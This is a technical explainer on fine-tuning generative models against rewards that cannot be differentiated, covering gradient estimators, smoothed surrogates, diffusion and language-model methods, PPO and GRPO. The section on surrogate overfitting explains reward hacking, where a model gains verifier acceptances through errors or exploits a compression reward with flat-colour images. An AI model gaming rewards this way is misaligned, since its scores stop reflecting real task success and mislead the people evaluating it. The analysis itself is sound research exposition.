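# Training on rewards that cannot be differentiated: smoothed surrogates and sampling from the model

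## Why a pass-or-fail reward has no gradient but its average does

Generative models produce text, images, molecules or computer code by sampling from a probability distribution learned from data. Developers often then fine-tune the model's parameters to increase a *reward*, a number that scores each output. They usually do this by gradient ascent, which computes the slope of the reward with respect to every parameter, takes a small step uphill, and repeats. The slope gives a direction for all of a large model's billions of parameters at once.

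Many useful rewards have no gradient. The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was rewarded in mathematics for matching the known final answer and in programming for writing code that passed test cases. In *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026), a multiple-choice answer scores 1 if its text matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not. An image generator in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) was rewarded according to the size of the compressed image file. In *OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained to mark the manipulated region of a doctored picture. One version of its reward is zero unless the overlap between the marked region and the true one reaches 0.6, so an improvement from 0.45 to 0.48 leaves the reward at zero.

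An *indicator reward* is 1 if an output passes a test and 0 if it does not. Rewards for matching an exact answer, passing a test suite or crossing a threshold are all of this kind. File size is not, since it takes many values, but its gradient is also zero wherever it exists. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that the JPEG encoder rounds to whole numbers and outputs a count of bytes. A small enough change to almost any image leaves that count unchanged. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, instead of requiring all of them, replaces one large jump in reward with several smaller ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this change speeds up early learning but leads to no higher peak performance.

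### Flat rewards and discrete outputs

A reward that is flat or jumps is an obstacle to differentiation, and so is an output made of discrete symbols. Either can occur without the other.

An image is a grid of numbers. A diffusion model, the common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in a series of differentiable steps, so a small change to a parameter changes every pixel slightly. If the reward is a similarity score from a neural network, it also changes slightly, and dividing that change by the change in the parameter gives the slope. If the reward is file size, it stays the same even though the pixels have changed.

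A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A small change to a parameter changes the probability of each token, but the token drawn stays the same until it abruptly switches to another. Even a smooth reward therefore can't be differentiated with respect to the parameters through the draw. A model that writes code for unit tests has this problem as well as a pass-or-fail reward.

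Smoothing the reward still leaves the tokens discrete, so differentiating through text requires a second approximation. This approximation, called a *relaxation*, replaces the discrete draw with a continuous quantity. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) is a recent attempt to build one.

### The average reward is smooth

Write θ for the model's parameters and p(x;θ) for the probability that the model produces output x. These probabilities, taken over all possible outputs, are the *output distribution*. The *expected reward* is the average reward over outputs drawn from it:

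J(θ) = E[R(x)] = Σ p(x;θ) R(x)

with an integral in place of the sum when outputs are continuous. For an indicator reward, every passing output contributes its probability and every failing output contributes nothing, so J(θ) is simply the probability of passing. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) writes out this reduction for language models trained against a *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct.

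In that sum, the parameters θ affect only the probability of each output. The reward R(x) is fixed for each output, even if it changes abruptly from one output to another. The probabilities vary smoothly with θ because a language model converts its internal values into token probabilities through a smooth function. Shen and colleagues likewise note that, for their metrics, the score of a single response has no derivative with respect to the parameters, but its expectation does.

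Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, answers "7" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "8" otherwise. The right answer is 7, so the reward is 1 for "7" and 0 for "8". The output and the reward are both discrete, but the expected reward is p, a smooth function of θ with slope p(1 − p). At θ = 0, the model is right half the time and the slope is 0.25. At θ = −5, it is right about 0.7% of the time and the slope is only 0.0066, but this is still positive, so increasing θ raises the expected reward.

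*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, describes a binary reward as a cliff "with no gradient to climb". This is true of the reward for a single output, but the expected reward does have a gradient. Training can still stall. If every output in a batch fails, the batch doesn't show how to increase the reward, and the gradient estimated from it is zero even though the true gradient is not.

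### Two ways to estimate the slope

There are too many possible texts or images to sum p(x;θ)R(x) over all of them, so the gradient of J has to be estimated from samples. Two classical methods do this.

The *score-function gradient* differentiates the probabilities and leaves the reward alone. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, hence ∇p = p ∇log p. Then:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(x) ∇p(x;θ)

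= Σ R(x) p(x;θ) ∇log p(x;θ)

= E[R(x) ∇log p(x;θ)]

The last line is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw some outputs, score each one, multiply each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and take the mean. With an indicator reward, failures contribute zero and each success pushes the parameters toward making that output more likely. For text, log p(x;θ) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which the network already computes. The procedure doesn't need the derivative of R. The estimate can be noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each score to reduce the noise.

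The formula goes back to the 1960s, when its early uses included designing stable nuclear reactors, according to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). Machine-learning researchers often call it REINFORCE, after an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, or "zeroth-order", because it uses only values of the reward. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* works through the same steps for machine translation, where the reward is BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that has no usable derivative.

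The formula holds only if the probabilities are differentiable in θ and the set of possible outputs does not change with θ. The survey gives a counterexample in which the second condition fails. Let x be uniform between 0 and θ, and let the reward be x. The average reward is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the formula gives −1/2 because it includes the effect of existing outputs becoming less likely as θ grows but omits the new outputs that a larger θ allows. A language model that samples from its full distribution avoids this problem because every token keeps some positive probability.

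The *pathwise gradient* goes through the output instead. It needs a recipe that turns random noise into an output by a differentiable route. The simplest is x = θ + σε, where ε is a draw from the standard bell curve and σ a fixed spread. The randomness now sits in ε, which does not depend on θ, so the derivative can move inside the average:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

∇J(θ) = E[R′(θ + σε)]

In practice, one draws the noise, builds the output from it, and computes the reward's gradient at that output. In a diffusion model, the whole chain of denoising steps turns the noise into the output. The method is also called "direct backpropagation", or the "reparameterised" or "first-order" gradient.

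Moving the derivative inside the average requires the reward to be a continuous function of θ for every fixed value of the noise, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. The reward can have corners, as when it stays at zero and then climbs in a straight line, but it cannot jump, so a step function fails the condition. The theorem in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) requires slightly more than continuity, including a local limit on how steep the simulated system can be. Where both estimates are valid, they average to the same gradient.

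### A threshold example

The difference between the two estimates is also clearest with a step function. Let the output be a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let the reward be 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Set θ = −1, so the mean output is one standard deviation below the threshold.

The probability of passing is the area under the bell curve to the right of zero, which is 0.159. Its slope with respect to θ is the height of the curve at zero, 0.242. Moving θ from −1 to −0.9 should therefore raise the pass probability by about 0.024. The exact probability at −0.9 is 0.184, an increase of 0.025.

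The pathwise estimate averages the slope of the reward at each sampled point. The reward is flat everywhere except at exactly x = 0, where a sample lands with probability zero. Every sample therefore gives a slope of zero, and so does the average of a million samples. Suh and colleagues use the same step function as their counterexample and point out that the measured variance is also zero, since every sample gives the same value. This is worse, because anyone who judges the estimate by its variance would think it was perfect.

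The score-function estimate multiplies each sample's reward by the gradient of log p, which is x − θ, or x + 1 here. Failing samples have zero reward, so they contribute nothing. Out of 1,000 samples, about 159 pass, and x + 1 averages 1.525 among them. Their contributions add up to close to 242, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.242, the true slope.

The pathwise estimate misses the slope of the average reward because it differentiates the reward one sample at a time. Raising θ by 0.01 moves every sample right by 0.01. Nearly all of them stay on the same side of the threshold, so their reward does not change. About 24 in 10,000 cross it, and the reward for each of those rises by a full point. The entire slope of the average comes from these crossings. A per-sample derivative considers only an infinitely small move, in which no sample crosses.

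### Putting a smooth function in the reward's place

A *smoothed surrogate* is a differentiable function that stands in for a reward with jumps or flat stretches. In the example, the curve S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/w)) could replace the test x ≥ 0. The *smoothing width* w sets the range over which the surrogate spreads the jump. With w = 0.5, a failing output at x = −1 scores 0.12 and the slope there is 0.21, so this output contributes a nonzero slope to the pathwise estimate. However, the estimate is now of the slope of the average of S, which generally differs from the slope of the pass probability. A very small width brings back much of the original difficulty. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a curve of the same form in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*

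Some surrogates come from a formula. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), a molecule scores 1 if a property lies in the permitted range, and outside that range the score falls along a bell curve as the distance grows. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) rebuilds JPEG compression from differentiable operations. Other surrogates are trained models. The chat system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is meant to keep users engaged. Because engagement has no derivative, its developers trained models to predict preferences and user behaviour, then optimised against those models. *TDM-R1* (2026) does something similar for fast image generators.

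A smooth reward can also be used to score samples without being differentiated. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that solve the equations of physics. A pass-or-fail test would accept a program whose error is below some tolerance. They instead treated the tolerance as random and rewarded the program with its chance of passing, which for their choice of distribution is e^(−error/T), where T is the average tolerance. This reward is also an average, but over tests instead of outputs. Unlike averaging over outputs, it changes the scores of individual outputs, so a program well inside the old tolerance no longer earns full marks.

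Their smooth reward cut the error by 38% compared with a reward that checked only whether the program ran. But that baseline had no information about accuracy, so the comparison mixes the effect of adding this information with the effect of smoothing. Shen and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, in which both rewards use the same overlap measure. The threshold reward led to an overlap of 51.29% and the exponential reward to 54.26%. The exponential reward probably did better because it ranks outputs that the threshold scores the same, so each sample carries more information. They attribute the gap to the zero derivative of the step function, but their training method never differentiates the reward.

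### Surrogate overfitting and two things it resembles

Training on a surrogate can raise the surrogate's score while the real reward stalls or falls, which is called *surrogate overfitting*. Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe a case where the surrogate used several neural networks to measure how similar an image was to the one a slower model would have made. Late in training, the score stayed at its maximum or kept rising after the images had stopped improving, and longer runs produced artefacts that the score did not penalise. They trained with the score-function gradient, so the problem can also occur in methods that do not differentiate the surrogate.

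Overfitting usually means memorising training data. The model passes the real test on its training prompts but fails on new ones, so testing it on new prompts reveals the problem. In surrogate overfitting, the real reward is disappointing even on the training prompts, and the only way to detect this is to compute the real reward alongside the surrogate.

A badly specified reward is a different fault, because the real reward does go up. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the responses that a verifier accepts into correct ones and accepted errors. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of a correct answer and a 5% chance of an accepted error, and training raises the second figure to 45% while the first stays the same. The pass probability rises from 35% to 75%, as the objective intends, but the model is no better at the task. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the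 reward as written while failing its purpose. It can also happen when the reward is for small file size. Tighkhorshid and colleagues identify a field of one flat colour as the extreme for their compression reward, and such a field does make a small file.

Papers use these terms more loosely. *DeepSeek-R1* gives "reward hacking" as the reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, but a learned model that stands in for a correctness check is a surrogate, so "surrogate overfitting" is the more exact term. Schulman and colleagues use "surrogate loss" in a different sense, for a function whose derivative equals the correct gradient estimate and which does not replace the reward.

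### The KL penalty

Nothing in J(θ) limits how far training changes the model. In the threshold example, the pass probability keeps rising as θ grows, and the slope is still positive at θ = 3, where 99.9% of outputs already pass. For a real model, such continued changes can reduce fluency, variety, or any other quality that the reward does not measure.

A common way to limit how far training moves the output distribution from that of the original model is a *KL penalty*, which is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under that model divided by its probability under the original. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and large when the trained model concentrates on outputs that the original almost never produced. Training then maximises J(θ) − β·KL, where the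 number β sets the strength of the penalty.

For two bell curves of standard deviation 1, with means θ and −1, the divergence is (θ + 1)²/2. With β = 0.2, the best θ in the example is about 0.63, where 74% of outputs pass. A larger β would keep the best θ closer to −1. Cai and colleagues use this kind of penalty to keep their model near a frozen copy from an earlier stage of training. Tighkhorshid and colleagues set β to 0.02 in one set of experiments and to zero in another, and they say they have not isolated the penalty's contribution.

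Four approaches to training on rewards without a gradient build on these ideas. The first replaces the reward with a smoothed surrogate and differentiates the surrogate through the model's output. The second keeps the reward, uses it to score samples from the model, and follows the score-function gradient. The third defines a target distribution, such as the original model restricted to outputs that pass, and trains the model toward it. The fourth, evolution strategies, randomly perturbs the model's parameters and moves them toward the perturbations that scored well.

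## The case for smoothing the reward and differentiating it

The main argument for differentiating a smoothed surrogate is that each sample provides more information, so training needs fewer samples. A reward is one number for a whole output. The surrogate's gradient with respect to a 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value, and each is the rate at which the score changes with that value. A method that only scores images has to infer these rates by comparing many images.

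Suppose an output consists of d numbers, each equal to its own mean plus independent standard normal noise, and the reward is their sum. The expected reward has a slope of 1 with respect to each mean. The pathwise gradient gives exactly 1 from a single sample. The single-sample score-function estimate for any one mean, with the average reward as a baseline, has a variance of d + 1, because the noise in the other numbers also changes the reward. With d = 1,000, it takes about 1,000 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the slope. Real rewards are more complicated, but *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) cites the same linear growth of variance with the number of dimensions.

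Differentiating the reward can make training much faster. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* presents DRaFT, which maximised a neural network's rating of image quality more than 200 times faster than the score-function method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*.

A usable gradient can come from a hand-written formula, a network trained to predict the reward, or a relaxation that lets gradients pass through discrete tokens.

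### Hand-written formulas and learned rewards

In the threshold example, where the mean output is −1, we can replace the test x ≥ 0 with a ramp that rises linearly from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1. The ramp's slope is 1/2 inside that band and zero outside it. About 48% of samples land in the band, so the pathwise estimate averages 0.239, while the true slope of the pass probability is 0.242. The ramp estimate is slightly biased but less noisy than the score-function estimate with a baseline. Its standard deviation for a single sample is 0.25 rather than 0.49, so it needs about a quarter as many samples for the same precision. A sigmoid behaves similarly, except that its slope stays slightly above zero far from the threshold. These results depend on the smoothing width, and a surrogate that is too wide can have its maximum in the wrong place.

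A hand-written formula may also measure something other than the original quantity. DRaFT's differentiable JPEG reward compresses each image by a fixed factor of four, decompresses it, and penalises the squared difference between the result and the original, instead of counting bytes. Simple images lose little in this process, and the fine-tuned model produced plain backgrounds with little fine detail. With the sign reversed, the model produced dense textures, and after excessive training it drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

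For some rewards nobody can write a formula at all. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, wanted to reward images that people prefer. They collected 136,892 comparisons between images made from the same prompt, and trained a network f to give the preferred image the higher score. For a preferred image a and a rejected image b, the training loss is

−log σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

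The loss is small when f ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. On one set of 40 prompts, the network agreed with the researchers' choices 64.5% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. The network is therefore an imperfect substitute for a person, but its output has a gradient with respect to every pixel.

### Backpropagation through an image generator

A gradient with respect to the pixels still has to reach the model's parameters. A diffusion model applies the same network at every denoising step, so its parameters affect the final image through all of these steps. Number the steps down from T to 1, so that step t turns x_t into x_(t−1) and x_0 is the finished image. By the chain rule,

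dx_0/dθ = Σ (∂x_0/∂x_(t−1)) · (∂x_(t−1)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over the steps and the last factor is the direct effect of the parameters at step t. Computing the whole sum requires the network's internal values from every step, which for 50 steps takes a great deal of memory.

Xu and colleagues avoided most of this overhead with Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). At any point in denoising, the network can predict the clean image directly. They scored these predictions along a 40-step process. Up to step 15, all the predictions scored low. From about step 30, the scores separated good images from poor ones, so a reward could be computed without finishing the process.

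ReFL draws a prompt and some starting noise, and picks one of the last ten denoising steps at random. It denoises down to that step without storing anything for differentiation. It then runs the network once more with storage on, predicts the clean image directly, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the reward network and that single denoising step. These updates alternate with ordinary training on captioned images, which is meant to prevent rapid overfitting to the reward.

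People then ranked images from the different models on 466 prompts written by users. ReFL's images beat those of the original model in 58.8% of comparisons. The best alternative, fine-tuning on a filtered dataset, won 55.2%. The margin is modest, but it comes from human judgments, so in this case a higher surrogate score came with better images.

DRaFT instead runs the sampler to the end and can differentiate through the whole chain. Two techniques make this practical. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input to each denoising step and recomputes the network's internal values during the backward pass, which takes more time but less memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to update by freezing each original weight matrix W and learning two small matrices A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx.

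Differentiating the whole chain worked less well than differentiating only the last steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* compares versions that differentiate the last K of 50 steps. The original model averages 0.270 on a learned preference score. After the same number of updates, the score was 0.303 for K = 50, 0.343 for K = 10, 0.350 for K = 5 and 0.347 for K = 1. The gradients grew very large as K increased. In the sum above, the term for step 50 contains the derivatives of 49 later steps multiplied together. If each one enlarged the gradient by just 10%, the product would be more than 100. Limiting the size of the gradient helped but did not eliminate the difference in scores.

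Truncation biases the gradient because it ignores how the parameters affect earlier steps. Training still changes those steps, since every step uses the same weights. When the researchers used the new weights for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed, and it took 10 to 20 steps with the new weights to change them substantially.

With K = 1, DRaFT slightly outperformed ReFL, at 0.347 against 0.343. Xu and colleagues had reported that using only the last step made training very unstable. The DRaFT experiments used LoRA and limited the size of the gradient, which may account for the difference. Another variant adds fresh noise to two copies of the finished image, denoises each in one step and adds up the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as plain K = 1 with about 10% more computation, and reached 0.354.

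### LaSRO: learning a surrogate during training

ReFL and DRaFT need a reward that is already differentiable. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) train a differentiable surrogate to imitate any reward that a computer can evaluate. Their method, LaSRO, is for image generators that need only one or two denoising steps. Developers train these generators to reproduce in one step what a slower model reaches in many. The main generator in the experiments takes about 0.15 seconds to make a 1024 by 1024 pixel image.

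Jia and colleagues argue that policy gradients, the usual name for score-function methods in reinforcement learning, suit these generators badly, partly because a two-step generator explores very little. It turns starting noise into a rough image, adds fresh noise once, and turns the result into the final image. For a given starting noise, all the variety comes from that one addition, whereas an ordinary sampler can add noise dozens of times.

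The second step is also deterministic, so it has no log-probability to differentiate. The score-function formula treats the reward of each sampled outcome as fixed. Here the sampled outcome is the noisy intermediate image, and changing the parameters changes the final image that the generator makes from it, which can change the reward. The formula omits this effect, so its gradient covers only the first step. A differentiable surrogate can supply the gradient through the second.

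Their remaining objection is that the score-function estimate is noisy. They made small changes to intermediate images and measured the change in reward relative to the size of each change. This ratio was larger for noisier images, and a two-step generator has to work from a very noisy one. Similar samples can therefore get very different rewards, which makes the estimate erratic. A many-step sampler makes the same transformation in more gradual steps, so this objection is about very fast generators and has little bearing on policy gradients elsewhere.

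LaSRO builds its surrogate from part of a pretrained diffusion model, with a small network on top that outputs a score. The surrogate takes as input *latents*, the compressed representations that the generator produces before a decoder turns them into pixels. Gradients therefore don't have to pass through the decoder, which saves time and memory.

To train the surrogate, the researchers sampled several images from the generator for each prompt and scored them with the real reward. The surrogate learned to rank the best image above the worst, using the same kind of loss as ImageReward. This procedure doesn't need the derivative of the real reward, but it does need images with different rewards, so for coarse rewards the researchers drew six images at a time. With a strict pass-or-fail reward, the surrogate can't learn from a set of six images that all fail.

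Fine-tuning then alternates between training the generator to increase the surrogate's score, for one or more gradient steps, and training the surrogate to rank the generator's latest images correctly. The surrogate needs this further training because it learned from the original generator's images, and fine-tuning changes the images the generator produces. LaSRO used one surrogate step per generator step for the ImageReward score, and fifty surrogate steps for every ten generator steps for a reward based on image captions. It also stops rewarding an image once its surrogate score is far enough above the recent average, and keeps training the generator on its original objective to preserve image quality.

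The main experiment used the ImageReward score as the real reward. This score is differentiable, but the researchers withheld its gradient from every method they compared. On prompts from a separate collection, LaSRO raised the score for two-step generation from 0.781 to 0.998. A policy-gradient method reached 0.830, a method based on preferences between pairs of images reached 0.821, and repeated training on the best of the model's own samples reached 0.836. For one-step generation, LaSRO raised the score from 0.609 to 0.946. These scores come from the real reward rather than the learned surrogate, so they rule out serious overfitting to the surrogate in this experiment. LaSRO also outperformed a version that used ImageReward's own gradient.

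Two further rewards had no usable gradient. One counts an image-recognition model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object has the colour named in the prompt. The other compares the prompt with a caption that a model writes for the image. Jia and colleagues report that LaSRO worked on both, but they compared it only with training on the best samples, because the other methods were unstable. The strongest numerical evidence for LaSRO therefore comes from a reward that did not need a surrogate.

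The 0.998 also depends on when training stops. Pushing the ImageReward score higher eventually made the images less realistic. The reported checkpoint for each method is the one whose images were statistically closest to a reference collection.

### Passing gradients through discrete tokens

Text needs a relaxation of the draw that picks each token, as well as a differentiable reward.

The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation starts from an exact way of making that draw. Take the logarithm of each token's probability, add independent random noise from a particular distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly its original probability. The randomness now sits in the noise, as the pathwise gradient requires, but picking the largest total is still a jump. Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, which turns the totals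 s_1, …, s_K into weights that add up to 1:

y_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ)

The *temperature* τ sets the amount of smoothing. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.49, −0.10 and −1.91, so the exact draw picks the second token. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00, which is almost a discrete choice. Lowering the temperature makes the samples more realistic but the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

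Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) independently discovered the same relaxation in *The Concrete Distribution*. With two options, it adds noise and then applies a sigmoid instead of a step function. They describe the resulting gradients as low in variance but biased, because they come from the relaxed problem rather than the discrete one.

Some programs accept only real tokens, so the *straight-through* version uses the discrete choice to compute the output, but differentiates as if it had used the soft weights. The reward then comes from a valid input, but the gradient is that of a slightly different calculation.

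In one test by Jang and colleagues, a network with discrete internal variables had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Its loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with the straight-through version and 73.1 with the score-function gradient. Maddison and colleagues found that their relaxation was sometimes better and sometimes worse than a stronger score-function method. These networks were small, with at most a few hundred discrete variables, far fewer than the tokens in a modern language model's vocabulary.

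### EntRGi: reward gradients for diffusion language models

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) applies relaxation to models of seven to eight billion parameters. A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step it has a probability distribution over tokens for every blank. The paper's method, EntRGi, adjusts these distributions to increase a reward model's score before the language model selects a token.

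The reward model is also a language model, and it represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A soft token is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Gradients can pass through it, but the reward model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, and an average of many may resemble none of them. A hard token, sampled from the distribution, avoids this problem because it is a real token. But the straight-through method computes the gradient as if the hard token were the soft one, and the two can be far apart.

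EntRGi mixes the two at each position:

input = (1 − w) · soft + w · hard, with w = H / log K

Here K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and H is the *entropy* of the distribution, which is zero when the model is certain and log K when all tokens are equally likely. When the model is nearly certain, the soft token is already close to a real one, so w is small and the soft token dominates; as the model becomes less sure, w grows and the input moves toward the hard token. At w = 0.5, the input is halfway between the soft token and the hard token, which is the straight-through input. The justification assumes that the reward model becomes less reliable as its input moves away from real tokens.

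The table compares four methods on prompts from three benchmarks. Each method generated four responses per prompt. The first number is the highest reward among the four, averaged over prompts. The number in brackets is a 1-to-5 score from a separate, much larger judge model.

| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no gradients | 2.99 (4.15) | 1.65 (3.91) | 5.11 (4.02) |
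| Soft tokens | 3.95 (4.22) | 2.30 (3.97) | 5.45 (4.02) |
| Straight-through | 3.62 (4.22) | 1.87 (3.93) | 5.11 (4.00) |
| EntRGi | 3.91 (4.25) | 2.44 (3.98) | 5.70 (4.04) |

EntRGi has the highest reward on two benchmarks and matches soft tokens within the margin of error on the third. It also gets higher scores from the judge, but these gains are much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 over the method without gradients. That method also used less computation because it didn't differentiate the reward model.

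EntRGi does not itself change the language model's parameters, so for fine-tuning, Tejaswi and colleagues use it to generate responses and then train the model to make those responses more likely. After the same number of training steps, this gave up to 70% more reward than a policy-gradient method, but it was faster in elapsed time in only one of four settings. EntRGi also needs a differentiable reward model, so it cannot use the result of a unit test unless someone first trains a network to predict that result.

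### Keeping the surrogate accurate where the model moves

The developers of these methods accept that a surrogate is useful only while it is accurate for the outputs the model currently produces. Gradient ascent also requires the surrogate's slope to be accurate, which accurate scores do not guarantee. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10. A surrogate trained on rankings can order its training images correctly and still have the wrong slope between them.

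LaSRO refits its surrogate reward as the generator changes, but each round needs new evaluations of the real reward. This offsets some of the sample savings that the gradient was meant to provide. If the real reward is human judgement, each round requires collecting more judgements.

When the surrogate stays fixed, more gradient steps can worsen the results. Tejaswi and colleagues found that three or four gradient steps per denoising step were usually safe. In one RM-Bench test, a fifth raised the highest reward from 4.62 to 4.67 while the outside judge's score fell from 4.07 to 3.99. The change is small, but it is what overfitting to the surrogate would produce.

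DRaFT's gains also transferred only partly between surrogates. A model fine-tuned on one network's estimate of human preferences improved from 0.270 to 0.287 on another network's score, about a fifth of the gain from training directly on that second score. The two networks were trained on different data, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in human preferences. Long training on the image-quality rating also made the outputs collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring picture, and randomly disabling up to 95% of the rating network's units during training did not prevent this.

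*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* compares three remedies by training on one preference score and checking the other: stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and shrinking the LoRA weights after training. Shrinking the weights, which moves the model part of the way back toward the original, worked best. The paper's showcase images come from a model that keeps 75% of the learned change.

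## The case for scoring samples with the reward as it is

Refitting, early stopping and KL penalties help keep a surrogate useful after training has changed the model. A method that samples outputs and scores them with the real reward has no surrogate, so it does not need these measures for that purpose. The expected reward is already smooth, so training can increase it directly using the score-function gradient, and on average a small enough update raises the pass probability itself.

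The argument holds only if the scores come from the reward that matters, such as a unit test or an exact answer check. A network that predicts human preferences is still a surrogate, even if nobody differentiates it.

### One training step for a language model

Suppose a language model samples eight complete answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker finds two of them correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each answer an *advantage*, which is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The training program multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability and averages the results. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the average, which makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

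Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a useless step in a solution that ended correctly. Over many samples, the probability of such a step increases little, because the step appears in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

This procedure is REINFORCE with a baseline. Subtracting a fixed baseline b does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1:

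E[b ∇log p(x)] = b Σ ∇p(x) = b ∇(1) = 0

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it is not quite fixed. With eight answers, this shrinks the average gradient to 7/8 of its true size but does not change its direction.

### How noisy the estimate is

The main drawback of the method is noise. In the threshold example, with θ = −1 and a true slope of 0.242, the estimate from one sample is the reward times x + 1. It is zero for the 84% of samples that fail and at least 1 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.585, more than twice the slope. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard error to about 0.06. The estimate then usually has the right direction, but its size is still off by about a quarter.

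Subtracting the average reward of 0.159 lowers the standard deviation to 0.490, so the same precision takes about 30% fewer samples. Failures now affect the update too. A sample at x = −2 has an advantage of −0.159 and x + 1 = −1, so their product is positive and the update moves θ up, away from the failure. The best baseline in this example, 0.40, would lower the standard deviation to 0.426, but the average reward is easier to estimate from the samples.

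The ramp surrogate still needs far fewer samples than the score-function estimate. But more samples can make the score-function estimate as precise as the compute budget allows, whereas they don't reduce a surrogate's bias.

### PPO and GRPO

Generating answers is expensive, so developers often use each batch for several gradient steps. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated model. The correction is to weight each answer by the ratio

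ρ(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The average of ρR over the old model's outputs is exactly the new model's expected reward. But if the two models differ a lot, a few outputs with a huge ratio ρ dominate the average and make it unreliable.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017, limits how much an update can gain from changing the ratio. For an answer with advantage A, it maximises

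min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits, and ε is often 0.2. A good answer stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than before, and a bad one stops once it is 20% less likely. If an earlier step made a good answer less likely, say with ρ = 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pulls the answer back up.

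PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the reward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* that critics take a lot of memory and can destabilise training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline, as in the example above. It keeps PPO's clipping, adds a KL penalty, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others.

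Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards changes how much that prompt counts. When half the answers pass, it multiplies the gradient by 2, and when one in eight passes, by about 3. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bias toward prompts that are very easy or very hard. For a pass-or-fail reward and a large group, the division amounts to maximising 2·arcsin(√p) for each prompt instead of its pass probability p. This function rises only when p rises, so the test itself is unchanged. But training may accept a loss on one prompt for a gain on another even when the trade lowers the average pass probability.

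### Why PPO's "surrogate" is not a surrogate reward

PPO scores samples with the original reward, although researchers commonly call its formula a "clipped surrogate objective". "Surrogate" here means that the formula uses the old model's samples to approximate the updated model's expected reward, not that it replaces the reward itself.

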